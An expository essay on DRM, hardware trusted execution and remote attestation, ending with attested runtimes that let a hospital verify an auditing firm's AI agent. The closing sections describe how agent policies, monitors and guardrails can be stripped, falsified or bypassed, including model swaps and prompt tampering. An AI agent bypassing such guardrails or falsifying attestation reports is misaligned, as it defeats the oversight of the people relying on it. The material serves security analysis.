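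This took several months. In Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), Felten explained that AACS LA could issue new keys quickly, but manufacturers also had to restructure their programs, or attackers would repeat the same analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007) likewise said the aim was to make attackers start from scratch. Studios reportedly postponed some releases while they waited. Felten guessed that attackers would extract the new keys within about three weeks of the update. A key for the new discs became public in late May, about seven weeks after AACS LA's announcement.

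Jon Healey of the *Los Angeles Times*, whom EFF quoted, called revocation "a blunt instrument" because it affected everyone who used the programs, whether or not they had copied a film. According to Digital Trends, Corel's customers also had to update the firmware of their disc drives, and they needed the updates to play both existing and new films. An honest customer who did not update could therefore lose access to discs that the leaked keys still opened. EFF added that pirated copies contain no blacklists, which gives customers another reason to prefer them.

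AACS can exclude a single player that has its own set of keys without affecting others of the same model. When several players share a set, excluding that set means all their owners must update or replace them.

### A leaked master key

Revocation fails if the secret behind all the device keys leaks. Intel's HDCP system encrypts video sent between devices, such as from a Blu-ray player to a television. A single master key generates the keys for every device. Silicon UK reported that this master key appeared on the internet in September 2010 and that Intel soon confirmed it was genuine.

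Anyone with the HDCP master key can create valid keys for a new device. If the licensing body blacklists those, the attacker can create more. The licensing body cannot revoke the master key without making all existing HDCP devices useless. Cryptographers warned in 2001 that an attacker with the keys of 40 devices could forge new keys as if he ran the system.

The leak did not necessarily increase copying at once. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quotes an assessment that breaking HDCP required special hardware, whereas a program could break CSS on an ordinary computer. On this view, the main danger to the studios was a black market in devices. People could also already copy films from discs, so the cable was only one of several sources.

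### When Microsoft revokes a PlayReady certificate

A streaming service can continue to supply a device that Microsoft considers compromised. Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation* explains that services' licence servers refuse devices on a revocation list. The services must update the list once a week, but newer server software lets them ignore individual entries.

In July 2022, Security Explorations told Microsoft that it had broken PlayReady on set-top boxes used by the broadcaster Canal+ in Poland. By the lab's account, Microsoft agreed that the boxes' certificate was compromised but expected to wait until the manufacturer had fixed the fault before revoking it, and said there was no sign of large-scale piracy or strong pressure from content owners. According to a 2024 notice from the lab, reposted as Bournemouth University's *Microsoft PlayReady deficiencies / content key sniffing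 on Windows*, Microsoft's general rule is to revoke when there is "a large amount of real-world piracy", such pressure, or both.

These statements come from the researchers, who were in dispute with Microsoft. Microsoft told SecurityWeek in 2022 that the problem concerned the service provider's settings and another company's client. Revoking a certificate shared by many set-top boxes would also cut off paying subscribers, which is a reason to wait for a repair. But Security Explorations asked how Microsoft could know that there was little piracy. The fault had been open for more than four years, and the films carried no watermarks that could have traced copies to it.

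Microsoft revoked the certificate on 12 August 2024, about two years after the report. In Security Explorations' *Microsoft PlayReady WMRMECC256 Key / root key issue (attack #5)* (2024), Gowdiak claimed he had his tool working again in less than an hour by giving it the identity of a Windows player. By then Canal+ had reportedly begun switching off its video-on-demand service on some older boxes, so their owners lost the service while the attack still worked.

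Such identities can leak in large numbers. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that an anonymous account had published a list of PlayReady certificates on GitHub, including some for the hardware-protected level that services use for their highest-quality video. Before each revocation, Microsoft must weigh the loss from further copying against the number of customers who would be cut off.

### The law against circumvention

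When the HDCP master key leaked, Intel told reporters that the technology would remain effective. According to TechSpot, Intel's reasons were that several hundred licensees would continue to use HDCP and that the law provided remedies against anyone who sold a device for getting around it. Intel was referring to the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools to defeat access or copy controls. The law thus supports DRM even when the technology is weak. An established manufacturer cannot openly sell a player that ignores DRM rules, even if the player would be easy to build.

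Seltzer argues that section 1201 restricts lawful manufacturers but does little to stop pirates. Attackers broke the widely used systems fairly quickly anyway, and attempts to suppress what they found have often spread it further. In 2007, AACS LA demanded that websites remove a 32-character key, and many users reposted it in response.

She also criticises the exemptions. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can permit some kinds of circumvention, but not the distribution of tools for it. A 2010 exemption allowed owners to unlock their smartphones to install other software or change their network, but it did not allow anyone to sell them a tool or unlock the phones for them. Similarly, the reviewer's right to quote from a protected book is of little use to her if nobody may supply the program she needs.

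Companies have also used laws of this kind outside entertainment. *Copyright and DRM* mentions attempts to stop people from refilling printer cartridges and repairing broken devices. In these cases, legal protection for a technical lock helps a manufacturer control the market for supplies and repairs.

Copyright law has been more effective against distributing copies than against breaking DRM. Record companies were able to shut down Napster, an early file-sharing service, by suing the company that ran its central index. Later systems had no central index, and record companies filed complaints against more than 30,000 individuals. Biddle and colleagues expected lawsuits to remain effective against global search indexes but not against sharing among friends, which is harder to observe.

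They also expected businesses to be less of a problem than consumers, because companies mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. This helps the hospital, because its auditor is a company. But section 1201 protects copyrighted works, and copyright does not cover facts such as a diagnosis, so the hospital would probably have to rely on privacy law and its contract.

### What Sony BMG's software did to customers' computers

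Section 1201 protects DRM from computer owners, but DRM can harm their computers. In 2005, Sony BMG sold music CDs with a copy-protection program called XCP, which installed itself on Windows computers. On 31 October, the security researcher Mark Russinovich revealed that XCP contained a rootkit, software that hides files and running programs from the computer's owner.

XCP hid everything whose name began with `$sys$`, no matter who had put it there. Within two weeks, criminals were distributing malicious programs that used the prefix to hide from antivirus software. Sony BMG then offered an uninstaller, but it left behind a component that any website could use to run code on the customer's computer. The company recalled the discs in November.

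The program hid itself because customers could otherwise have removed it. A trusted client has to resist the computer's owner, who is also responsible for keeping the computer secure. Customers took on the risk even though XCP did very little to protect the music. The discs had to play on ordinary CD players, so the music was not encrypted, and anyone could copy it on a computer without XCP.

The auditing firm could raise the same objection to a monitor from the hospital. If the monitor runs with full privileges and the firm isn't allowed to inspect it, a fault in the monitor could expose the records of the firm's other clients.

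### Delay and deterrence

Defenders of DRM can accept that every system will eventually fail and still argue that DRM is worth having. A film earns much of its money soon after release, so a studio may benefit if DRM delays illegal copies by a few months. Buying a film may also be easier than finding an illegal copy. When Biddle and colleagues wrote, a customer had to be very determined or very short of money to download a film rather than rent it for a few dollars.

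Felten put the argument about delay into a model in the Princeton CITP series. He considered the extra revenue that unbreakable protection would bring compared with no protection, and asked how much of it studios would keep if attackers repeatedly broke players and the authority revoked each one. His approximate answer was:

`share kept = C / (C + L)`

C is the average time attackers need to break another player, and L is the commercial life of a disc. If a disc sells for twelve weeks, the studio keeps 20 per cent of the extra revenue when attackers need three weeks, and 75 per cent when they need 36, slightly less time than Gowdiak spent on PlayReady for Windows. Felten had no good data for either value, but he expected C to be weeks and L to be months, which would be bad for AACS.

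The model assumes that the authority can revoke a compromised player as soon as attackers use it widely. The Canal+ certificate stayed valid for two years after the lab's report, and a studio in that position would keep less than the formula predicts. The extra revenue may also be negative. Felten and Halderman could not play their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS did not accept the video cards. Customers with the same problem might stop buying discs. Biddle and colleagues argued that a seller would probably make more money from unprotected songs than protected ones, because the protected song costs money and is less useful than the free illegal copy.

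The success of DVDs complicates the arguments both for and against DRM. Biddle and colleagues report that DVDs succeeded "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry", even though programmers broke their copy protection, CSS, in 1999. Customers evidently accepted the restrictions, contrary to the argument that DRM drives buyers away. But they kept buying discs after the protection failed, so the studios may have needed it less than they thought.

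The large streaming services still use DRM, and *Copyright and DRM* dates its use in standard web browsers to 2017. Its continued use shows that studios still want it and that most customers tolerate it, but not how much copying it prevents. Streaming services also offer convenience at a low price, which Biddle and colleagues recommended as the best way to compete with illegal copies. The services can close a subscriber's account from their own servers, which would work without DRM on the subscriber's device.

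The Canal+ case fits this explanation. Gowdiak's attack worked on a library of more than 18,000 films for at least two years, and Microsoft saw no sign of large-scale piracy. If Microsoft was right, a weak system was good enough because few people had the method or wanted to use it. But Security Explorations said nobody could have detected the copying, and if that is true, the case doesn't support the defence. On the available evidence, DRM probably delays some copies and discourages casual sharing, while price and convenience may account for much of streaming's success.

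Delay helps the hospital much less. Nine months may cover most of a film's commercial life, but a diagnosis can remain sensitive for as long as the patient lives. The hospital must therefore rely more on deterring the firm.

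## Moving enforcement into hardware and attesting it remotely

A player written entirely in software has to use its key in memory that the device's owner can read. A chip can instead hold the key and decrypt the film inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Remote attestation lets the provider check whether it is dealing with such a chip or with a program that imitates one.

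Stefik's trusted systems exchanged certificates and nonces, but a system could still pass this check after its owner changed the software, as long as the key stayed in place. Attestation fixes this by making the signed statement also identify the software.

### The attestation procedure

Suppose the hospital rents a server from a cloud company and wants to run its patient database there without letting the company read it. The chip maker has put a secret signing key into the server's processor and issued a certificate for the matching public key. Before the hospital sends any records, the two sides go through these steps:

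1. The server loads the database program, and the processor computes a hash of its code. This hash is called the measurement, and changing a single instruction produces a different one.
2. The hospital sends a fresh nonce.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the program's public key.
4. The hospital checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates back to the chip maker. It also checks that the maker has not revoked the key and considers the machine's security updates current.
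5. The hospital compares the nonce with the one it sent, and the measurement with the value it expects. It worked out that value earlier from a copy of the program that it had inspected.
6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the records so that only the program's private key can open them.

In simplified notation, where H is the hash function:

`measurement = H(program)`

`report = Sign(processor key; measurement, nonce, program's public key)`

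The processor's key usually certifies a second key, called the attestation key, which signs the reports. The nonce stops the cloud company from replaying an old report. The program's public key stops the company from receiving the records on an unprotected server by passing the challenge to a genuine machine elsewhere and returning that machine's report.

A valid report shows that a certified processor loaded this exact program and that only this program can open the records. Both conclusions assume that the hardware works as designed and that nobody has extracted its keys. The report does not show that the program is safe. If the database has a bug that exposes other patients' records, its hash still matches the expected one. If an attacker uses the bug to take over the program after the check, the next report may look the same, because the measurement describes the code as it was when it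 was loaded.

A measurement of the program also leaves out the data it works on. The cloud company could restart the genuine program with last week's database, and the hash would still match. To detect this rollback, the program still needs a trustworthy counter or an outside record of the database's latest version.

### From the Trusted Platform Module to SGX

In 1999, a group of computer companies that included IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to develop a common security chip for ordinary PCs. This became the TPM, whose counter can protect a song's play count. The TPM also stores measurements. As the computer starts, each program measures the next one before running it, and the chip adds the result to a running value:

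`new value = H(old value, H(next program))`

Software can extend this value but cannot set it to a number of its choice. A tampered program therefore changes the final value even if it reports everything after itself accurately, because an earlier program measured it before it ran. The first program in the chain must be one that an attacker cannot replace.

This design has two drawbacks for a film studio. First, the final value depends on all the software the computer measured as it started, so the studio would need a list of acceptable values for a huge number of software combinations, and every update would add more. Second, the player runs outside the TPM. The TPM can withhold a key from an unapproved system, but once it releases the key, the player uses it in the computer's main memory.

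Microsoft's Palladium project, which became public in 2002, tried to solve the second problem. Protected programs would run beside ordinary Windows in memory that other programs could not read, with secure connections to the keyboard and screen. The TPM would keep their keys and attest to their code. Microsoft renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in 2003 but never released the complete design. The TPM became a standard part of PCs, and Windows uses it to protect disk encryption keys.

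Intel built similar isolation into the processor with Software Guard Extensions (SGX). Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* dates its introduction to 2015, the same year as the 4K Blu-ray format. A program can place its sensitive parts in an enclave, a region of memory that other software cannot read, even with full administrative privileges. The processor measures the enclave's code and initial data, so a verifier needs to know only the hash of one small program.

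### Confidential virtual machines

Developers had to write or adapt their programs for enclaves. Confidential virtual machines avoid much of this work by protecting a whole virtual computer, including its operating system and programs. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. SecurityWeek reported that customers of cloud providers such as Microsoft and Google could in many cases turn on TDX with a simple setting, and that Intel offered it alongside SGX. The tradeoff is weaker security, because the measured software now includes an operating system and therefore many more possible bugs.

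Nvidia extended the approach to the graphics processors that run AI models. According to ACM Queue, Nvidia's H100 chip measures its own software at startup, signs the measurements and opens a secure connection to a driver inside the main processor's TEE. A customer can then check both chips.

Intel also weakened memory encryption when it moved SGX from PCs to servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Poster*, a summary of their research on server TEEs, that Intel wanted to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. To do this, Intel gave up the earlier design's protection against attackers who alter memory or replay its old contents. The encryption also became deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text.

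### Streaming and the 4K Blu-ray discs that stopped playing

The main streaming DRM systems also use TEEs. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems for Secure Mobile Content* (Markantonakis, 2023) lists Apple's FairPlay as a widely used system alongside Widevine and PlayReady. Widevine's hardware-protected level is L1, and PlayReady's is SL3000. At these levels, the device decrypts and decodes the film inside protected hardware, and the owner's programs never receive the film key.

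Not every customer has suitable hardware. Jauch, who works for a DRM supplier, reports in *Hardware-backed DRM in Chrome on Windows* that Chrome has supported SL3000 since version 142, but only on Windows 11 and with certain combinations of processor and graphics chip. Jauch advises services to provide a fallback for everyone else. A fallback to software protection gives an attacker an easier target unless the service limits it to low-definition video.

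4K Blu-ray on PCs had no such fallback. The licence terms required players to protect the video with hardware, and CyberLink, the maker of the player PowerDVD, said SGX was the only method available. Intel then removed SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th-generation Core series, but kept it in its Xeon server processors. Intel confirmed in a support article that computers with these consumer processors cannot play 4K Blu-ray discs, while ordinary high-definition discs still work.

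CyberLink suggested that customers who wanted to play the discs stay with 7th- to 10th-generation processors. Brinkmann (2022) reports in *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* that the company also advised them not to install Windows 11 or update Intel's drivers, since either step might remove SGX support. Game consoles with a disc drive and standalone 4K players continued to work. CyberLink later announced that it would end 4K disc playback in its latest versions after October 2023, even for customers with the older processors.

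These customers lost the use of their discs because the new processors lacked SGX, not because anyone had broken it. A provider that requires one manufacturer's hardware depends on that manufacturer to keep making it, and so do its customers. An unprotected copy of the same film would have played on the new processors.

### How well hardware has protected streaming

A June 2025 talk at Recon dealt with attacks on hardware DRM. It covered a smart TV that used TrustZone (a TEE for ARM processors) and Intel's protected path for audio and video. According to its announcement, the talk would show that hardware DRM keys might be easier to obtain than expected "under the right conditions". The announcement did not specify the conditions or say which keys the speaker had obtained, so it is weak evidence about current devices.

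In a June 2026 talk, *Now Playing in Plaintext*, Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues reported that they had extracted decrypted audio from streams protected by Widevine L1 and PlayReady SL3000. They needed full control of the computer, which its owner has, but no special equipment. The hardware kept the keys and the decoding secret, but the sound had to leave the protected area to reach the loudspeakers, and the researchers could copy it once it had left.

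This method copied the digital sound directly, without the loss of quality that Stefik had counted on. The result covers only audio. HDCP usually encrypts the picture as it leaves the computer, although its master key has leaked.

Ruytenberg and colleagues found no easy fix. Services could restrict sound to HDCP-protected outputs, but then most headphones and loudspeakers would stop working. Extending the TEE to the audio hardware would make every existing audio device obsolete. The researchers reported the problem in September 2025 and were still waiting for the companies' response nine months later.

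Their slides list no earlier known vulnerabilities in L1 or SL3000. Someone may still have obtained keys without publishing an attack, and an anonymous account had already released some certificates for PlayReady's hardware level. But hardware has protected film keys better than software has. Gowdiak's attack on PlayReady for Windows yielded the film keys, whereas the 2026 attack yielded only the sound the device played.

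### Three physical attacks on server TEEs

Researchers published three inexpensive attacks on server TEEs in autumn 2025. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then TEE.fail, which extended their work to newer servers. The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025) reports the cost of WireTap, and Chuang and colleagues report the cost of TEE.fail.

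| Attack | Access required | Cost | What the attackers could obtain | Threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access to the motherboard, plus high software privileges on AMD systems | Less than 50 euros | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory, including attestation keys; data in AMD's confidential virtual machines | Intel and AMD both exclude the attack |
| WireTap | Physical access to the server's memory hardware | About $1,000 | SGX attestation keys | Intel excludes the attack |
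| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Less than $1,000 | Keys for forging SGX and TDX reports; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine | Intel and AMD both exclude the attack |

A threat model specifies which attackers a product should resist. Intel says that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption gives only limited secrecy and no protection against alteration or replay, and it cites a 2021 publication where it had already said so. Intel takes the same position on the third attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it would not provide mitigations for Battering RAM. It later announced the same for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

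The low prices matter because some companies had defended their use of TEEs by arguing that physical attacks required a laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for comparable equipment. They built theirs from second-hand parts and say hobbyists could carry out the attack.

### What a stolen attestation key makes possible

Reading one server's memory exposes the data on that server. A stolen attestation key is more useful, because an attacker can use it to sign a report for any program on any machine. In the hospital's case, the cloud company could use the key to sign a report that contains the expected hash while running an altered database without protection. The nonce, the signature and the certificates would all pass the hospital's checks.

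Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with keys from an Intel server whose security updates were current. They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own, so that a customer would believe an unprotected program was running in a TEE.

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that each SGX processor has its own key, so stealing one key exposes only that processor's identity. However, a remote verifier cannot tell whether a thief or the genuine hardware signed a report. If the verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief can use one server's key to forge reports for all the others. This resembles the "break once, break everywhere" weakness that Biddle and colleagues identified in CSS. Intel can revoke a key it knows is stolen, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace.

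The Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions, added a weakness of its own by giving all its validating computers the same master key and relying on SGX to hide it. The whole system therefore depended on a single secret, as HDCP did with its master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained the Secret Network's key by attacking one computer.

Repairs are difficult because the weakness lies in the hardware that encrypts memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix this part of existing processors with an update. Intel offers an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But this mode addresses changes to memory, and TEE.fail, which observes memory, also affects those processors. Some other physical flaws are easier to repair. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw in the company's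 security processor that AMD fixed with updates in December 2025, although the flaw was outside its threat model.

### Who has the chip

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected to the makers' position, arguing that physical access is exactly what a TEE should protect against. He described a TEE as a way to separate three roles: a cloud provider runs the chip, a chip maker secures it and a customer controls the data. The news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) also criticised companies of all sizes for making exaggerated promises about TEEs.

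Intel and AMD did disclose that they exclude physical attacks, and a TEE without physical protection still has uses. It can protect a customer's data from another customer on the same server, or from an intruder who has taken over the operating system remotely. But Schneier's objection is strong where the customer distrusts the cloud company, because that company has physical access to the server. KU Leuven gives the example of data centre maintenance staff, who would need only limited access to the motherboard to carry out an attack.

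How far a provider can rely on a TEE therefore depends largely on whether the party it wants to restrict has physical possession of the chip:

| Party the TEE should restrict | Possession of the chip | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on a cloud server | No | Needs help from someone inside the data centre |
| The cloud company | Yes | Possible, but risks its reputation and contracts |
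| An anonymous member of a blockchain network | Yes | Possible in private, with a possible profit |
| A subscriber who watches films at home | Yes | Possible in private, for as long as the subscriber likes |

The mismatch is clearest in blockchain networks. Chuang and colleagues explain that the makers designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides physical security. Many blockchain projects used TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator, and let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever the machine was.

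Possession of the hardware does not always determine whether an attack succeeds. The home subscriber owns the chip, yet Ruytenberg and colleagues obtained only sound and no keys. An attacker can also sometimes succeed without touching the hardware. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious cloud host used software it controlled to read the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats that software as untrusted, so the attack defeated a protection AMD had promised. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists earlier attacks on SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX from 2023 and 2024, including CacheWarp, which it calls the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered data.

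A verifier can reduce the danger by checking where the chip is. Intel suggests that server owners identify which processors' certificates they hold, so that customers know whose physical security they rely on. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors. If the hospital accepts reports only from twenty named processors in a guarded data centre, a key stolen from any other processor is useless against it. The hospital must then trust whoever guards the building and compiles the list, although the hardware was supposed to make such trust unnecessary. The same applies to attested agents, since the auditing firm may own its servers or rent them from a cloud company.

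### Protection for the owner or against the owner

Attestation can also work against the computer's owner. A streaming service that requires it can refuse any machine whose software it has not approved, even if the owner changed the software for a harmless reason. In an undated Tom's Hardware interview, *Does Trusted Computing provide security for users or from them?*, Schneier feared that companies were presenting such technology as security for customers when it mainly served the media industry. He also expected customers to have little choice, because a few media companies and the two main operating system makers could agree to impose DRM on almost everyone.

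The 4K Blu-ray case supports part of this objection. Customers who wanted to watch discs they had bought were advised not to install a new operating system or new drivers, although updates often fix security flaws. Hardware DRM can also make customers easier to track. Ruytenberg and colleagues say its identifier comes from a key in the TEE, so a customer whose TEE is in the graphics chip can't change the identifier without replacing the chip.

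The usual reply is that owners use the same technology for their own protection. Schneier accepted this in the interview and called cryptographic hardware "a really good security tool against bad things on your computer", if its makers design it properly. A laptop's TPM can withhold the disk key if someone has tampered with the start-up software. A company can check that its employees' computers have not been altered before letting them connect to its network. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists encrypted chats among the things that server TEEs protect. In that case, the technology restricts the company that runs the server, to the benefit of a private person.

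Both sides are describing the same mechanism, but its uses differ in who decides which measurements are acceptable and what the owner loses by refusing. A laptop owner chooses to encrypt her disk and can turn the protection off, whereas a film studio sets its own conditions and a customer who rejects them cannot watch the film.

A chip maker could restore the owner's control by letting her order the chip to sign a false report. She could then use an unapproved player without the studio noticing. But the chip would have to give every owner this power, so an employer could no longer rely on reports from employees who owned their laptops, and the hospital could no longer rely on reports from the cloud company, which owns the server.

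Schneier considered this a political rather than a technical problem and blamed the lack of competition between operating systems. He argued that customers with hundreds to choose from would pick one without DRM. The objection has less force when the party asked for attestation is a company that can negotiate its contract. The auditing firm can ask for a higher fee in return for attestation or decline the work, while a film viewer can only accept the studio's terms or go without.

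## Attested runtimes for agents operated by someone else

If the auditing firm agrees to attestation, the hospital still has to decide what the signed report should prove. The hospital wants to know that the firm's runtime will restrict an agent that chooses its own next step, whereas a film studio wants to know that a player will follow fixed instructions.

The restrictions can go in the text the model reads, in ordinary software the firm runs, or in a protected program that a third party vouches for. The table lists the weakest option first.

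| Where the policy is | What the hospital has to trust | How the firm could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the model's context | The model to comply, and the firm to include the text | Leave the text out |
| Checks by the firm's own software | The firm's computers to report accurately | Report the approved set-up while running another |
| A program attested from outside the firm | The chip maker or cloud company, and the program itself | Find a gap in the program or the policy |

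Most research on agent permissions addresses threats other than the company operating the agent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 systems that let users decide what an agent may do. Ten guard against a benign agent that makes mistakes or follows instructions hidden in its data. Only one treats the company behind the agent or its platform as the adversary. A system can therefore do well in its own tests and still give the hospital little protection against the firm.

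### Policy text in the model's context

In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose a security standard for agents that places much of the protection in the model's context. Marked blocks of text there identify untrusted content and state the applicable policies, which can be in ordinary English. In one example, a policy bars an email assistant from processing messages labelled "Confidential". The user asks for a weekly report, a tool returns 1,337 emails, and the assistant replies that it has left out the ten confidential ones.

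By that point, the confidential emails are in the model's context. The policy may affect what the model writes about them, but the runtime has received them and can store them. The firm would likewise have a patient's record before the model could act on any rule about it.

Compliance is also uncertain. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may misread such policies or only partly follow them, and that small models may not reason well enough to apply them. They list benchmarks for this protection as future work. Michael and Roesner put systems that rely on the agent's "best-effort compliance" in the weakest class in their survey.

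A2AS also includes a stronger protection, behaviour certificates, which list the tools, files and commands an agent may use. Code outside the model enforces the list, so a ban on writing files holds even if the model tries to write one. This helps an operator control its own agent. But the auditing firm assembles the context and runs the code, so it can remove both the policy text and the certificate check. Like a copyright notice on a disc, the policy text states terms to the firm but cannot enforce them.

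### Checks by the operator's own software

A runtime can also compare an agent's set-up with an approved version. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes such checks for agents from different organisations that work together. Before an agent acts, a monitor confirms that the agent is running the approved model and search tool. The monitor also hashes the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, and compares the result with a stored hash.

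The researchers tested the design in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five models. In one attack, someone secretly replaced the agent's model. The check stopped this attack in every trial. Without the check, the attack was never stopped, because the replacement did its job normally. For attacks that altered the system prompt, the check raised the share stopped from 27 to 100 per cent.

Across all 14 attacks, the share rose from 43 to 84 per cent when the researchers also turned on checks of identity, certificates and tool calls, though some of the values behind these totals are inferred. For the 11 attacks run in every configuration, it rose from 40 to 80 per cent. Five language models judged whether each attack had succeeded, and four were also among the models tested. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks took less than a fifth of a millisecond per request.

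In the simulation, the checks ran in the same process as the agent and were "not signed reports". Nguyen and Husain explain that a signature would have added nothing, because no separate, untrusted party produced the measurements. In the hospital's case, such a party does produce them.

Nguyen and Husain also released a software package in which each request carries a signed report of the agent's model, tools and prompt. The receiving organisation compares this report with the approved set-up. However, the caller's own computer writes the report, and the caller's certificate authority records what counts as approved. If the auditing firm is the caller, it supplies both halves of the comparison. The check could still reveal that an intruder had changed the firm's agent, as long as the computer reported accurately, but it would not reveal a change that the firm wanted to hide. Nguyen and Husain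 acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify its reports. They suggest hardware attestation as a remedy but have not built it.

An ordinary identity credential has the same weakness. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of identities for AI systems, points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

The word "attestation" can also refer to a check in the opposite direction. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "behavioural attestation" for a system that protects supercomputer centres. The system records which files, tools and network addresses an agent uses and compares them with what the agent's task allows. The centre runs the verifier to catch agents that an attacker has hijacked. The hospital needs evidence about the party that runs the monitor, and this method assumes that party is trustworthy.

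### Proof-of-Guardrail

For evidence that the firm cannot write itself, the signature has to come from outside the firm. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system of this kind for chatbots. A developer offers an agent online and claims that a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false content, checks its answers. Users cannot see the developer's server, and the developer does not want to publish the agent's prompts. The system works in five steps:

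1. The developer starts a public program, the wrapper, inside a TEE. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and the TEE measures them.
2. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent. The measurement does not cover the agent, so nobody else needs to see it.
3. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers through the guardrail.
4. The wrapper hashes the user's question together with the final answer. The TEE signs a document that contains this hash and the wrapper's measurement.
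5. The user works out the expected measurement from the public code, hashes her own copies of the question and answer, and checks that everything matches.

In simplified notation:

`commitment = H(question, answer)`

`proof = Sign(TEE key; measurement of wrapper, commitment)`

A valid proof ties one answer to one exact version of the guardrail. The measurement changes if the developer weakens the guardrail, and an answer she edits afterwards no longer matches the commitment.

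Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an Amazon cloud TEE called Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the answer in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These tests show that the signatures and hashes work as intended, but they do not include attempts to get harmful content past an intact guardrail.

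The protection slowed the system by 25 to 38 per cent. In one set of tests, the agent took 2.8 seconds to answer instead of 2.1. Signing added about a tenth of a second.

The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server that would otherwise have been enough, mainly because the whole guardrail system has to fit in the enclave's memory. A month of continuous use costs about $140 instead of $8. The difference might matter to a hobbyist but probably not to a company that audits medical treatment.

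### Why a valid proof is not proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence that an agent is safe, partly because guardrails make mistakes. The content filter in their tests, Llama Guard 3, caught 54 per cent of unsafe content, and only 59 per cent of what it flagged was unsafe. The system would issue an equally valid proof for the unsafe content that the filter missed, because the filter did run.

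The guardrail's code must be public so that users can work out the expected measurement, but this also lets a dishonest developer study the code and look for misleading answers that the guardrail accepts. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with false advice.

The wrapper may also have flaws. The private agent runs inside the enclave and may be able to bypass the guardrail if it can execute arbitrary commands there. The measurement would still be correct, because the TEE took it before the agent was loaded. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code.

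In the demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the commitment covers the answer but not the question, so someone shown only the answer and the proof cannot tell what the agent was asked. The hospital should insist on a commitment that covers both, because "the treatment followed the guideline" is useful only if the proof ties it to the right patient's record.

For the hospital, the largest gap is secrecy. The proof would show that the firm had run a particular check, but the firm could still keep a copy of the record. Jin and colleagues assume that the developer may read both the question and the answer. Their agent also sent its text outside the enclave, because it called GPT-5.1 and the content filter through other companies' services. The wrapper's public code shows which services it contacts, but users have to decide whether to trust those services.

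### Omega

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that aims to keep the data secret as well. The agents run in an AMD confidential virtual machine and the model runs on an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode, so text stays in protected hardware when an agent queries the model.

Several agents share one virtual machine, and Omega's design uses the processor's privilege levels to separate them from the software that supervises them. An agent has no network access of its own. To use a tool or contact another agent, it has to send the request to a supervising program, which checks it against a policy. The policy can restrict which servers and functions the agent uses and what values it sends. It can also limit the number of calls or require a person's approval. In simplified notation, the hospital's limit of one report could read:

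`allow if: server = hospital, function = send report, calls ≤ 1`

Before sending any data to Omega, a user checks an attestation of the platform, including the graphics chip. After the task, she receives a second report that covers the model, the agent, the policies, her input and the result, along with the relevant part of a tamper-evident log. Measuring the platform, model and agent takes about 25 seconds, but Omega can reuse these measurements, so later requests need only about 0.2 seconds to measure the new input and result. Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin to prove that if the chips' own attestation works, a user who accepts the second report has a result from a genuine Omega system.

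Omega is designed mainly to protect against the cloud company, but its division of roles could also suit the hospital. As the user, the hospital would submit the record and a policy and receive the result. The firm would supply the agent, which Omega treats as untrusted. But the firm would need a model it could load into the protected machine, and it might prefer one that its maker offers only as an online service.

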